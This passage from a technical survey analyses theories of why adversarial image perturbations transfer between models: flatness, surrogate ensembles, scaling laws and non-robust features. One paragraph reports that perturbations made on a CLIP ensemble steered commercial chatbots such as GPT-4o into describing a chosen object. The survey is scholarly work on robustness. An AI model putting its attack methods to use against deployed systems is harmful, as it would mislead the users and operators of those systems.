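Smaller values mean a flatter neighbourhood. In the paper's classification, RAP controls $\Psi_0$ and PGN controls $\Psi_1$. The new attack, AFA, aims at a weighted average, $\Psi=\beta\Psi_0+(1-\beta)\Psi_1$. Written in terms of the ordinary loss, the bound that is meant to justify it is

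$$\mathbb E_u[\ell_G(x'+u)]\ge\ell_F(x')-\Psi-\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest discrepancy between the two models' losses near $x'$. With a surrogate loss of 4, a $\Psi$ of 0.3 and a $\Delta$ of 1, the target's average loss around the example is at least 2.7. With a $\Delta$ of 4, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. An attacker has no way to measure $\Delta$.

The bound also gives no reason to prefer the combined measure. The loss can't drop by more than the steepest slope times the distance, so $\Psi_1$ is never smaller than $\Psi_0$, and using $\Psi_0$ alone gives a bound at least as tight. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap between the losses anywhere in the neighbourhood, the target's loss at $x'$ is at least $\ell_F(x')-\Delta$, with no flatness term. Flatness enters only because the bound concerns the average over neighbouring points.

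Both measures take a maximum over the whole neighbourhood, so a steep drop increases both if it is inside the radius and has no effect otherwise. An attack that could compute either measure exactly would detect any such drop, so deceptive flatness within the radius must arise because real attacks check only a few points. The theorem doesn't address how attacks search the neighbourhood.

Inferring attack success from loss requires a separate assumption that models on which the adversarial example has a higher loss also tend to misclassify more examples. The evidence for this is a plot of two attacks from one surrogate to seven targets. The assumption is reasonable as a tendency, but doubling a target's weights, as in the earlier toy case, can change the loss without changing any predicted label.

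The researchers tested AFA on 1,000 images with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. The table gives success rates for examples made on Inception-v3.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 80.6% | 84.5% | 23.7% | 17.0% |
| PGN | 90.5% | 85.6% | 50.7% | 64.4% |
| AFA | 95.2% | 89.9% | 56.7% | 73.0% |

These figures are not comparable with Fan and colleagues'. RAP transferred from ResNet-50 to a ViT 62.6% of the time in their experiments and 25.2% of the time in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

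It's also doubtful that AFA's lead comes from the combined measure. When the researchers followed the approximate gradient of their objective, it changed sign after about seven of the ten steps, so they added the loss gradients at three neighbouring points, which improved the attack considerably. With the published settings, the flatness term has a weight of about 0.003, while the gradient at the example and the three added ones have a weight of 1 each. In practice, the attack in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* therefore mostly sums gradients over nearby points, much like the older methods that make the gradient steadier. Raising the loss at several neighbouring points does favour high plateaus, so the results are compatible with the flatness account, but they hardly test the dual-order theory.

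### How the two accounts relate

The interaction explanation covers a wider range of methods, including RAP, at least formally. Flatness most directly explains attacks that search for flat regions, and it extends naturally to averaging over noisy copies, because the average loss around a narrow peak is low. Neither explanation includes a proof for random resizing or shifting, even though the transformation attack BSR beat RAP on both transformers in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

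Low interaction and flatness are also different properties, and neither implies the other. Interaction depends on how the loss builds up between the clean image and the adversarial one, and flatness on how the loss behaves around the adversarial one. If the surrogate's loss is exactly linear, all interactions are zero, but the loss is as steep at the adversarial example as anywhere else, so the example isn't flat. Conversely, if two units raise the loss by 1 each and by 3 together, and the loss then levels off at 3, the example is flat but the interaction is 1.

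The proof that RAP reduces interactions does not close this gap. *Proving Common Mechanisms* models the loss as convex, which means that it only curves upwards. Any point with zero slope is then a minimum, so the high plateaus that RAP looks for can't exist in this model. The proof may describe something that RAP does, but not flat maxima.

Low curvature in the surrogate probably makes both properties easier to achieve, which would help to explain why smooth surrogates work well and why some methods fit both accounts. Neither account would be complete, though, because an attacker computes interaction and flatness on the surrogate, so a given adversarial example has the same values whatever the target model. Those values might explain why GoogLeNet was a poor surrogate, but not why it was an easy target, or why the same examples fool VGG-16 so much more often than ViT.

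*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) treats this missing information as part of the problem. It derives a bound that includes both flatness and the discrepancy between models, and argues that both matter. Its attack, an extension of RAP, looks for examples that are flat on several deliberately different surrogates. Using several gives the attacker some indirect evidence about how an unseen model might differ from any one of them.

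## Why do several surrogate models work better than one?

A perturbation made on one surrogate can exploit a weakness that no other model has. But one that works on ten surrogates at once has to exploit something they have in common, which an eleventh model may well have too. The first-order formula from Demontis and colleagues makes this intuition precise for small perturbations.

Suppose the attacker has $N$ surrogates whose gradients all have the same length. Any two of these gradients have cosine $r$, and each has cosine $\rho$ with the target's gradient. If the attacker follows the average of the surrogates' gradients, the cosine between that average and the target's gradient is

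$$\cos\theta_N=\frac{\rho\sqrt N}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)\,r}}.$$

Averaging the surrogates' gradients tends to cancel the parts they don't share and keep the common part. With $r=\rho=0.05$, the cosine is 0.05 for one surrogate, 0.09 for four, 0.15 for 16 and 0.20 for 64. It can't exceed about 0.22, so each additional surrogate helps less.

The choice of surrogates also matters. If they resemble each other much more than they resemble the target ($r=0.5$, $\rho=0.05$), even 64 of them reach a cosine of only 0.07 with the target.

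### Surrogates as a sample

Yao and colleagues offer a theory that does not depend on gradients. They treat the surrogates as a sample from the population of models that the attacker wants to fool, much as learning theory treats training images as a sample from all images. Nobody can compute the expected loss over that population, $L_P(z)$, which they call the population risk, so the attacker maximises the empirical risk instead, the average over the $N$ surrogates:

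$$L_E(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(f(\theta_i;x'),y).$$

The table sets out the analogy.

| Training a model | Attacking with an ensemble |
|---|---|
| Training images | Surrogate models |
| The model's parameters | The pixels of the adversarial example |
| Average loss on the training images | Empirical risk $L_E$ |
| Expected loss on new images | Population risk $L_P$ |
| A model that fits only its training images | An example that fools only its surrogates |

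However, an attacker may adjust 150,000 pixel values to suit fewer than twenty surrogates. A model with that many parameters and so few training images would normally overfit badly, and only the perturbation budget limits how closely the attacker can fit the perturbation to the surrogates.

Recall that the transferability error is $L_P(z^*)-L_P(z)$, where $z^*$ is the best example within the budget. If the attacker really finds the maximum of $L_E$, then $L_E(z)\ge L_E(z^*)$, and so

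$$TE(z,\varepsilon)\le\big[L_P(z^*)-L_E(z^*)\big]+\big[L_E(z)-L_P(z)\big]\le 2\sup_{z}|L_P(z)-L_E(z)|.$$

For example, if the two risks never differ by more than 0.3, the error is at most 0.6. The rest of the theory concerns how large that difference can be and what makes up the population risk.

### Vulnerability and diversity

For the second question, Yao and colleagues use the squared loss $[f(\theta;x')-y]^2$ with labels of +1 and −1. Let $\bar f$ be the average output over the population. We can write each model's error as $(f-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

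$$L_P(z)=\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{diversity}},$$

$$TE(z,\varepsilon)=L_P(z^*)-\text{vulnerability}-\text{diversity}.$$

Suppose the true label is +1 and three models output −1, −0.5 and 0 on an adversarial example. Their squared losses are 4, 2.25 and 1, with an average of 2.417. The average output is −0.5, so the vulnerability is 2.25, and the remaining 0.167 is the variance of the outputs.

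The paper concludes that an attacker should choose strong and diverse surrogates. But the variance in this equation is over the whole population of models, including the targets, so the attacker cannot change it by picking different surrogates. A second version of the equation uses the surrogates' own variance, but it decomposes the empirical risk, so it doesn't show that the example will fool any model other than the surrogates.

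More diversity also doesn't necessarily mean that an example fools more models. Suppose an example produces outputs of −0.5 and −0.5 in one population of two models, and −1.5 and 0.5 in another. The average output is −0.5 in both populations, so the vulnerability is 2.25 in both. The second population has a variance of 1, which raises its average loss to 3.25, compared with 2.25 for the first. But the example fools both models in the first population and only one in the second, so an attacker who cares about the success rate would prefer the first.

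Another problem with the squared loss is that it penalises a model for being too sure of the right answer. An output of 3 on an image labelled +1 has a loss of 4, the same as an output of −1. The appendix avoids this with a version for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for ordinary labels amounts to the cross-entropy loss used in most attacks. (The appendix first defines the divergence with its arguments in an order that makes the loss infinite, but the proof uses the right order.) With two possible labels, if two models give the true label probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, their average loss is 1.498, of which 1.386 is vulnerability and 0.112 is diversity.

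The researchers also describe a trade-off between the two terms, average loss and diversity. For example, if the outputs can only lie between −1 and 1, the highest possible average loss is 4. Reaching it requires every model to output −1, which makes the diversity zero.

### How tight is the bound?

To limit the difference between the two risks, Yao and colleagues borrow a measure of complexity from learning theory. Let each $\sigma_i$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The ensemble complexity is

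$$\mathcal R_N(\mathcal Z)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell(f(\theta_i;x),y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal Z$ is the space of possible inputs with their labels. The signs divide the surrogates at random into two groups, and the supremum looks for an input that has a high loss on the first group and a low loss on the second. If such an input exists for every division, an attacker can easily find examples that suit one set of models and no other. (At least one circulating text of the paper has the supremum over the signs, which may be a conversion error. Since losses are never negative, that would simply give the models' average loss. The paper's proofs take the supremum over the inputs, as here.)

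For instance, if two surrogates have losses between 0 and 1, and some input can fool either one but not the other, the supremum is 1 for the signs (+,+), 0.5 for each mixed pair and 0 for (−,−), so the complexity is 0.5. If the two surrogates are identical, the mixed pairs give 0 and the complexity is 0.25. Complexity is therefore lower, and so better, for surrogates that behave alike, which conflicts with the advice to make them diverse. The researchers acknowledge a trade-off between complexity and diversity.

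For fully connected networks with $l$ layers, they show that

$$\mathcal R_N(\mathcal Z)\le\frac{\big(\sqrt{2l\log 2}+1\big)BT}{\sqrt N},$$

where $B$ is the greatest length of an input and $T$ is the product, over the layers, of the largest weight-matrix norm that any surrogate has in that layer. More surrogates and smaller weights both lower this bound.

Theorem 4.3 then limits the transferability error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

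$$TE(z,\varepsilon)\le4\mathcal R_N(\mathcal Z)+3\beta\,\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{N}\Big[\Big(2+\frac1\gamma\Big)\ln2+\ln\frac1\delta+\frac1\alpha\ln H_\alpha\Big]}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the highest value the loss can take, $\alpha$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma=\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The Hellinger integral $H_\alpha$ measures how far the joint distribution of the surrogates' parameters is from what it would be if the surrogates were independent. It equals 1 for independent surrogates and grows as they become more dependent.

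Both terms in the theorem's bound tend to fall as $N$ rises, as expected, but the constants are very large. For independent surrogates with $\gamma=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term at $N=18$ is about 3.1 times the maximum loss. The transferability error can never exceed the maximum loss, so the bound gives no information. The second term alone stays above the maximum loss until $N$ passes 170, or about 91 if $\gamma$ is close to 1, which suits independent surrogates better. The first term adds to this, and for three-layer networks at $N=18$, the complexity formula makes it about $2.9\,BT$, where $BT$ is the largest output that weights of this size allow.

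This bound is loose, but like many bounds in learning theory, it can still correctly show what helps an attacker and what doesn't. For example, suppose an attacker draws one model from $t$ equally likely ones and uses $N$ copies of it. With $\alpha=2$, the Hellinger integral is $t^{N-1}$, and the second term never falls below about $\beta\sqrt{18\ln t}$, however large $N$ is. The term should behave this way because extra copies give the attacker no new information.

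A more optimistic example in the appendix suggests that the second term can vanish even if a small core of surrogates matters and the rest are sampled from that core. But the calculation seems to let the rest take any parameters. If they really were copies of the core models, they would behave like the copies above.

"Diverse" also changes meaning between the decomposition, where it means that the models' outputs vary, and the theorem, where it means that the surrogates are statistically independent. Models can behave alike and still be independent. Two people drawn at random from a population of tall people are both tall, yet the draws are independent. In the same way, networks trained with separate random seeds can be independent draws from a population of models that all behave alike. Yao and colleagues argue that surrogates are not independent because they tend to get the same easy images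 right, but this similarity does not rule out independence. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer surrogates whose outputs vary more.

The appendix also contains a version based on information theory, which captures overfitting more directly. For independent surrogates and a suitable $\alpha$, it reduces to

$$\big|\mathbb E[L_P(z)-L_E(z)]\big|\le\beta\sqrt{\frac{I(\theta^N;z)}{2N}},$$

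where $I(\theta^N;z)$ is the mutual information between the surrogates and the adversarial example, meaning how much one could learn about those particular surrogates by looking at the example. With 18 surrogates and 9 nats of information (about 13 bits), the average gap is at most half the maximum loss. Unfortunately an image has room for hundreds of thousands of bits, and the paper does not measure how many an attack uses.

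### The experiments with 54 models

Yao and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used six small architectures as surrogates, three fully connected and three convolutional. They trained each architecture with every combination of three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which made 54 models. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on the same dataset.

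As the attack ran for up to 20 steps, the success rate and the loss rose steadily on all three datasets. The variance of the surrogates' outputs was about a tenth of the loss. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the variance first rose and then fell. We would expect this if the attack first fools some of the surrogates and then nearly all of them, since their outputs differ most when only some are fooled.

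The researchers then added surrogates one at a time, up to 18 in a single attack. Success rose with the number of surrogates on every dataset. But on CIFAR-10, the variance sometimes fell as the ensemble grew, and it was about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability. So the diversity term, the more novel part of the decomposition, accounts for almost none of the improvement there. Diverse surrogates might still help indirectly, by leading the attack to an example with higher vulnerability, but the equation doesn't describe that effect.

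The fully connected surrogates were added first and the convolutional ones later, and the target was also convolutional. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from adding models that were more like the target, rather than from having more models.

The evidence on complexity is mixed, as the theory allows. When the researchers capped the size of the weights, attacks were strongest with a moderate cap. Accuracy under attack averaged 77.9% with that cap, compared with 92.1% with the tightest and 80.5% with the loosest. On ImageNet, they retrained three surrogates with a loss that led to smaller weights, and attack success rose from 66.0% to 68.9% on ResNet-50 and from 37.3% to 39.0% on ViT-B/16. These gains don't show that complexity itself was responsible, because smaller weights also tend to make a surrogate smoother, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out about Wang and Farnia's experiments.

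### Whose population?

The theory's most important assumption is that the target comes from the same population as the surrogates. Taken literally, a shared parameter space means that they all have the same architecture. Yao and colleagues state that the theorem extends to targets whose parameters follow a different distribution, citing Appendix C.5, which replaces the population of parameters with a population $D$ of models, such as all models with a low error rate. This allows mixed architectures, but the surrogates and the target must still both come from $D$.

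An attacker who downloads a handful of convolutional networks has not drawn a random sample of all accurate models. If the targets come from a different population $Q$, a short calculation gives

$$TE_Q(z)\le TE_P(z)+2\Delta,\qquad\Delta=\sup_{z}|L_Q(z)-L_P(z)|,$$

with the supremum over examples within the budget. Adding surrogates from the original population can reduce the first term but leaves $\Delta$ unchanged. This is the ensemble version of the model-difference term in the theory of Fan and colleagues, and it is probably where the gap between architecture families belongs. In the ImageNet experiment, for instance, the three-model ensemble fooled ResNet-50 far more often than ViT-B/16.

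A low error rate does not make $\Delta$ small either. Yao and colleagues discuss a lemma from *TRS* that bounds how often two models disagree. If both have error rates of at most $\epsilon$ on clean images, they disagree on at most a share $2\epsilon+\rho$ of adversarial examples, where $\rho$ (here not a cosine) is the total variation distance between the distributions of adversarial and clean images. If the two distributions don't overlap, $\rho$ is 1. Attacked images carry patterns that hardly ever occur in photographs, so $\rho$ is probably close to 1, and the bound then allows almost any amount of disagreement.

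### Common weaknesses

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, ask what kind of example the attacker should look for, given only a few surrogates. They write the attack as minimising a loss $L$, the negative of the usual one. For each model $f_i$, let $p_i$ be the local optimum nearest to the adversarial example $x$, and $H_i$ the Hessian there. The gradient at an optimum is zero, so the expected loss is roughly

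$$\mathbb E\Big[L(f_i(p_i),y)+\tfrac12(x-p_i)^\top H_i(x-p_i)\Big].$$

The researchers assume that there is little to gain from the first term, because earlier work suggests that a network's local optima are about equally good. They bound the second:

$$\mathbb E\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i(x-p_i)\big]\le\mathbb E\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb E\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big].$$

The first factor is small when the models' losses are flat around their optima, and the second is small when $x$ lies close to an optimum of every model. The paper calls an example with both properties a common weakness. Closeness to every model's optimum addresses the previous section's concern that another model's high-loss region might lie elsewhere.

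The inequality depends on flatness and distance being unrelated across models. Suppose one model has a curvature of 10 and an optimum 2 away, while another has a curvature of 2 and an optimum 1 away. The left side is the average of $10\times2^2=40$ and $2\times1^2=2$, which is 21, but the right side is only $6\times2.5=15$. The researchers treat the two quantities as independent, which would be enough, but whether they are independent in real networks has to be tested.

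Since the optima are hard to locate, they replace the distance with a quantity that an attacker can compute:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x-p_i\|_2^2\le-\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j<i}g_i\cdot g_j,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of surrogate $i$ at $x$ and $M$ is the largest value of $\|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$. They conclude that the attacker should make the surrogates' gradients more similar. But the inequality can't hold everywhere. For two identical surrogates with a nonzero gradient, the right side is negative, and a squared distance cannot be. It makes sense where the gradients add up to zero, as they do at an optimum of the whole ensemble. There the right side equals $M/n$ times the sum of the squared gradient lengths, so a smaller value means that every surrogate is near its own optimum. It doesn't mean that their gradients point the same way.

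Chen and colleagues tested CWA, the attack built on these ideas, on 31 image classifiers. Against the strongest defended models, its success rate was 30 percentage points higher than that of a standard ensemble attack with momentum. As with the flatness-based attacks, this result supports the general idea more than the particular inequalities.

### Should surrogates agree or differ?

The two theories seem to give opposite advice, since Yao and colleagues favour diverse surrogates and Chen and colleagues favour agreement between them. Practical methods divide in the same way. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang et al., 2024) emphasises the differences between surrogates by updating the perturbation on individual models in turn. SVRE is meant to stop those differences from disturbing the attack, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes it as a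 way to stabilise the gradient.

The cosine formula from the start of this section suggests how both can be right. With 16 surrogates and $r=\rho=0.05$, the averaged gradient has a cosine of 0.15 with the target's. If the surrogates become more like each other but no more like the target, so that $r$ rises to 0.2 while $\rho$ stays at 0.05, the cosine falls to 0.10. But if the attacker finds a region of the image space where all the models, including the target, agree more, so that $r$ and $\rho$ both rise to 0.2, the cosine rises to 0.40. So it makes sense to choose surrogates that differ and then look for a perturbation on which they agree.

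Defenders also want diversity, but for a different purpose. An ensemble trained with *TRS* is meant to stop an example made on one member from fooling the others, so what matters is transfer among the members, which depends on $r$. An attacker with an ensemble of surrogates wants to fool a model outside it, which depends on $\rho$ as well. With three surrogates and $\rho=0.1$, lowering $r$ from 1 to 0 raises the cosine with the outside target from 0.10 to 0.17, while first-order transfer between the three falls to nothing. The same change helps whoever attacks with the ensemble and whoever defends with it. (This assumes that $\rho$ stays the same. Training members to differ from each other could also make them differ from everyone else's models, and they would then be worse surrogates.)

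The decomposition into vulnerability and diversity can be read in the same two ways. If a defender's ensemble classifies by averaging its members' outputs, its loss is the vulnerability term, which equals the members' average loss minus their variance. In the example with outputs of −1.5 and 0.5, the members' average loss is 3.25 and the ensemble's loss is 2.25. More variance therefore protects the ensemble if the average loss is fixed, but if the vulnerability is fixed, it raises the individual models' average loss, which is the quantity used in the attacker's theory. Yao and colleagues note that their result applies to defence in roughly this way.

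### How transfer grows with the number of surrogates

Most attacks use only a few surrogates. In 2022, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* compared ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates and found that larger ensembles fooled the target more often. However, the attack in that paper also queries the target, so its success is not due to transfer alone.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of the number of surrogates without queries. They collected 64 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and picked ensembles of 1 to 64 at random. The targets were seven other models, including Swin transformers and the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The researchers attacked 100 images, aiming at five chosen labels, and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. With $T$ surrogates, the success rate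 closely followed

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C.$$

Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points. This pattern can hold only in the middle of the curve, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Untargeted attacks succeed more easily, so the researchers had to reduce the pixel limit to 2/255 to see the trend.

The slope $\alpha$ depended on the target's architecture, and for a fixed label, targets with the same architecture had the same slope. A theory with a single population and a single bound cannot account for this dependence on architecture. Large ensembles also worked against defended models, raising the attack success rate by more than 20 percentage points on adversarially trained targets and by more than 30 on DiffPure, a defence that tries to remove the adversarial perturbation from an image before classifying it.

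None of the theory predicts the logarithm. The bound from Yao and colleagues is still vacuous at 64 surrogates. In the scaling study's theorem, the gap to the best possible population loss shrinks like $D/(2T)$ for cross-entropy loss, where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $T$ is the number of surrogates. Images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours have 150,528 pixel values, so at $T=64$ the expression is about 1,176, whereas the losses in the experiment were roughly between 0 and 10. The theorem describes what happens as $T$ grows without limit, and 64 surrogates are far too few for images of this size. Liu and colleagues also note that their models are not independent draws from one distribution, and they treat the theorem only as a sign that the attack converges.

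The logarithmic trend also appeared only with attacks designed to handle disagreement between surrogates, such as CWA and SVRE. With a plain average, success still rose with the number of surrogates, but less. The researchers found that the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew, and they conjecture that this happens because the gradients of ordinary networks point in nearly random directions. But the average of 64 perpendicular gradients is still an eighth as long as each one. Random directions alone would not shrink it that far, so some of the gradients probably opposed each other.

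It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from averaging. A larger random ensemble is more likely to contain a close relative of the target. The 64 surrogates included ResNets, which are related to ResNeXt, and several transformers. Liu and colleagues report that success varied greatly with the choice of models when the ensemble was small, which fits this explanation. Adding surrogates only from families far from the target's could separate the two effects.

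The researchers then replaced the classifiers with 12 versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and attacked commercial chatbots that accept images. With changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, mentioned a cat for 99% of the images aimed at "cat" and a car for 52% of those aimed at "car". With a limit of 8/255, the rates fell to 58% and 22%.

These perturbations may not be adversarial in the usual sense. As the ensemble of classifiers grew, the perturbations looked increasingly like the object the attacker had chosen, and the researchers note that with a larger pixel limit the attack becomes a way to generate images. A chatbot that reports a cat may be describing something faintly visible in the picture. If so, the weakness many models share could be a pattern in the data that they have all learned.

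## How much of transfer comes from the data rather than the models?

Models with different designs and different training images still learn from the same kind of data, which may be the source of whatever they have in common. Even the digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate sets of images could have learned the same patterns. If transfer came entirely from the data, adversarial examples should transfer between any two accurate but vulnerable models for the same task.

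### How much adversarial space do two models share?

An image usually has many adversarial directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted them by looking for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that each fool the surrogate within the same $\ell_2$ budget. Suppose the loss is linear and the label changes once the loss has risen by a fraction $\alpha$ of what a full step along the gradient would achieve. For an image with $d$ pixels, the largest possible number of such perturbations is

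$$k=\min\{\lfloor 1/\alpha^2\rfloor,\;d\}.$$

If a fifth of the full rise is enough, each perturbation needs a cosine of at least 0.2 with the gradient, or a squared cosine of at least 0.04. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so $k$ is 1/0.04, or 25.

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 5, the researchers found an average of 44.28 such directions on one fully connected network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Between two convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, but random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the target 63% of the time. A mixture of the directions can point closer to the gradient than any one of them does, which may explain why the perturbations transferred more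 often than the individual directions. On the same data, then, 56% of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks and 15% between the convolutional ones.

The exact number of dimensions in an adversarial subspace means little by itself, because it depends on the perturbation budget. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, for single networks, the distance to the boundary grows smoothly as the subspace gains dimensions, fastest over the first few. This suggests that an adversarial subspace has no sharp cutoff in dimension.

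Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are. They moved in a straight line from each test image until each model changed its label, then took the difference between the two distances. They did this in three directions: adversarial, towards the nearest image of another class, and towards a random input. For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary, in all three directions.

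For two neural networks on MNIST, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the target had gone through adversarial training. Even then, a step of about 2.3 would on average cross both boundaries, within the attack's budget of 5. The gap fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the smallest perturbations that fool one network transfer poorly, because such perturbations stop inside it. The gaps were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to how their implementation handled multiple classes.

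### When the data are enough, and when they are not

For some tasks, an attacker doesn't need a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the MNIST images of 3s and, separately, those of 7s, then shifted every image by a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's.

| Model | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
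| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

No model was used to make these perturbations, so the errors must come from a pattern in the data that all four models use to some extent. Some of the shifted images show a faint "ghost" of the other digit. The method also worked on the Android apps in DREBIN, where changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features cut a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

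The accompanying theorem gives a condition under which such a shift fools a model. Write the model as $f(x)=w^\top\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi$ is everything before the last layer. Let $m$ be half the difference between the two class averages after $\phi$, and $\kappa$ the cosine between $w$ and $m$. The shift moves an image's features by $a\,m$ plus $c$ times a perpendicular vector of the same length as $m$. For labels $y$ of +1 and −1, the shift fools the model on at least some images if $\kappa$ is well above the model's error rate and

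$$\mathbb E[-ya]\ge1+\frac{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}{\kappa}\,\mathbb E|c|.$$

The 1 means that the shift has to carry the average image to the midpoint between the classes. The other term allows for sideways movement, which might push the score back up. (The paper prints $1-\kappa$ instead of the square root, which is too small. With $\kappa=0.5$, $-ya=2$ and $|c|=1$, the printed condition holds, yet an average image can keep its label.)

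For a linear model, the condition depends only on the size of the shift and the distance between the class averages. For any other model, it also depends on $\phi$. The convolutional network did not meet the paper's version of the condition, and it lost the least accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues then built a dataset on which transfer fails. On unmodified images of 3s and 7s, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then gave two pixels in the centre of every image positive or negative values, with opposite signs in 3s and matching signs in 7s. Neither pixel alone indicates the digit, so the linear model doesn't use them. The quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit.

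Both models were accurate, but small perturbations could fool each of them. Those that fooled the linear model changed the digit's strokes, while those that fooled the quadratic model changed whether the two signs matched, and neither kind transferred. This artificial example, known as the XOR counterexample, shows that accuracy and vulnerability are not enough for transfer, because two models can learn different predictive patterns from the same images.

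### A shared perturbation that nobody may find

A theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, seems to contradict this, since it covers any two accurate classifiers. They assume that a generator $g$ produces the images from random codes $z$ with a standard Gaussian distribution. The generator must be smooth, meaning that

$$\|g(z)-g(z')\|\le\omega(\|z-z'\|_2)$$

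for some increasing function $\omega$, so that similar codes give similar images. Let $f$ and $h$ be two classifiers that disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images (here $\delta$ is not a perturbation), and suppose that $f$ gives no label to more than a share $\tfrac12-\delta$ of them. Theorem 3 then states that

$$\Pr\big[\exists v:\|v\|\le\eta,\;f(x+v)\ne f(x),\;h(x+v)\ne h(x)\big]\ge1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}-2\delta.$$

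The proof uses the fact that, for a standard Gaussian distribution in any number of dimensions, if a set holds at least half of the probability, then at least 97.7% of the probability lies within a distance of 2 of that set. For each label, the proof applies this fact to the set of codes whose images neither classifier gives that label. This set holds at least half of the probability, so most of the codes outside it are close to it. A small change to one of those codes is then enough to make both classifiers give the image a different label, and because the generator is smooth, the image changes only a little.

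The $2\delta$ removes the images on which the classifiers already disagree. If $f$ labels an image "cat" and $h$ labels it "dog", the proof subtracts the image twice, once for each label. Suppose $\omega(t)=Lt$ and each classifier is wrong on 5% of images, so $\delta$ is at most 0.1. For perturbations of size $2L$, the bound is $1-0.17-0.20=0.63$. Part of the $2\delta$ is unnecessary because the proof discards some probability when it sums over the labels. Keeping that probability raises the bound to 0.71.

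Fawzi and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a shared perturbation exists, but an attacker has only the surrogate and may find a different one. In the XOR data, for example, a perturbation that changes both the strokes and the two central pixels fools both models, but an attack on either model alone finds only the half that fools that model. In Yao and colleagues' terms, the theorem concerns the best possible example $z^*$, and the transferability error can still be large.

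The theorem also depends only on how often the classifiers disagree and how they divide the images between labels. Its result stays the same if the surrogate and target swap roles, or if a vision transformer with equal disagreement replaces VGG-16.

The guaranteed perturbations are far larger than the smallest ones that work. By the same argument, for a single classifier on CIFAR-10, a quarter of images have an adversarial perturbation of at most 10% of the typical image's length. On a VGG network, 0.023% was enough for a quarter of the images. But 10% is not unreasonably large for a transfer attack. If pixel values are typically about half the maximum, changing each one by 16/255 gives a perturbation of about 12%.

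### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a more specific account of what models take from the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

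$$\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs, but not under adversarial perturbation. Suppose two features both have an average agreement of 0.5 with the label, and a perturbation can lower the first only to 0.4 but the second to −0.3. The first is robust and the second is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both equally, since it rewards whatever predicts the label.

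To test whether models use such features, the researchers trained networks on images that look mislabelled. They perturbed each training image until an ordinary network classified it differently, then relabelled it to match. For example, they invisibly altered a picture of a cat so that the network classified it as a dog, and labelled it "dog" in the new training set. The new labels were random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every cat a dog. They then trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

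| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

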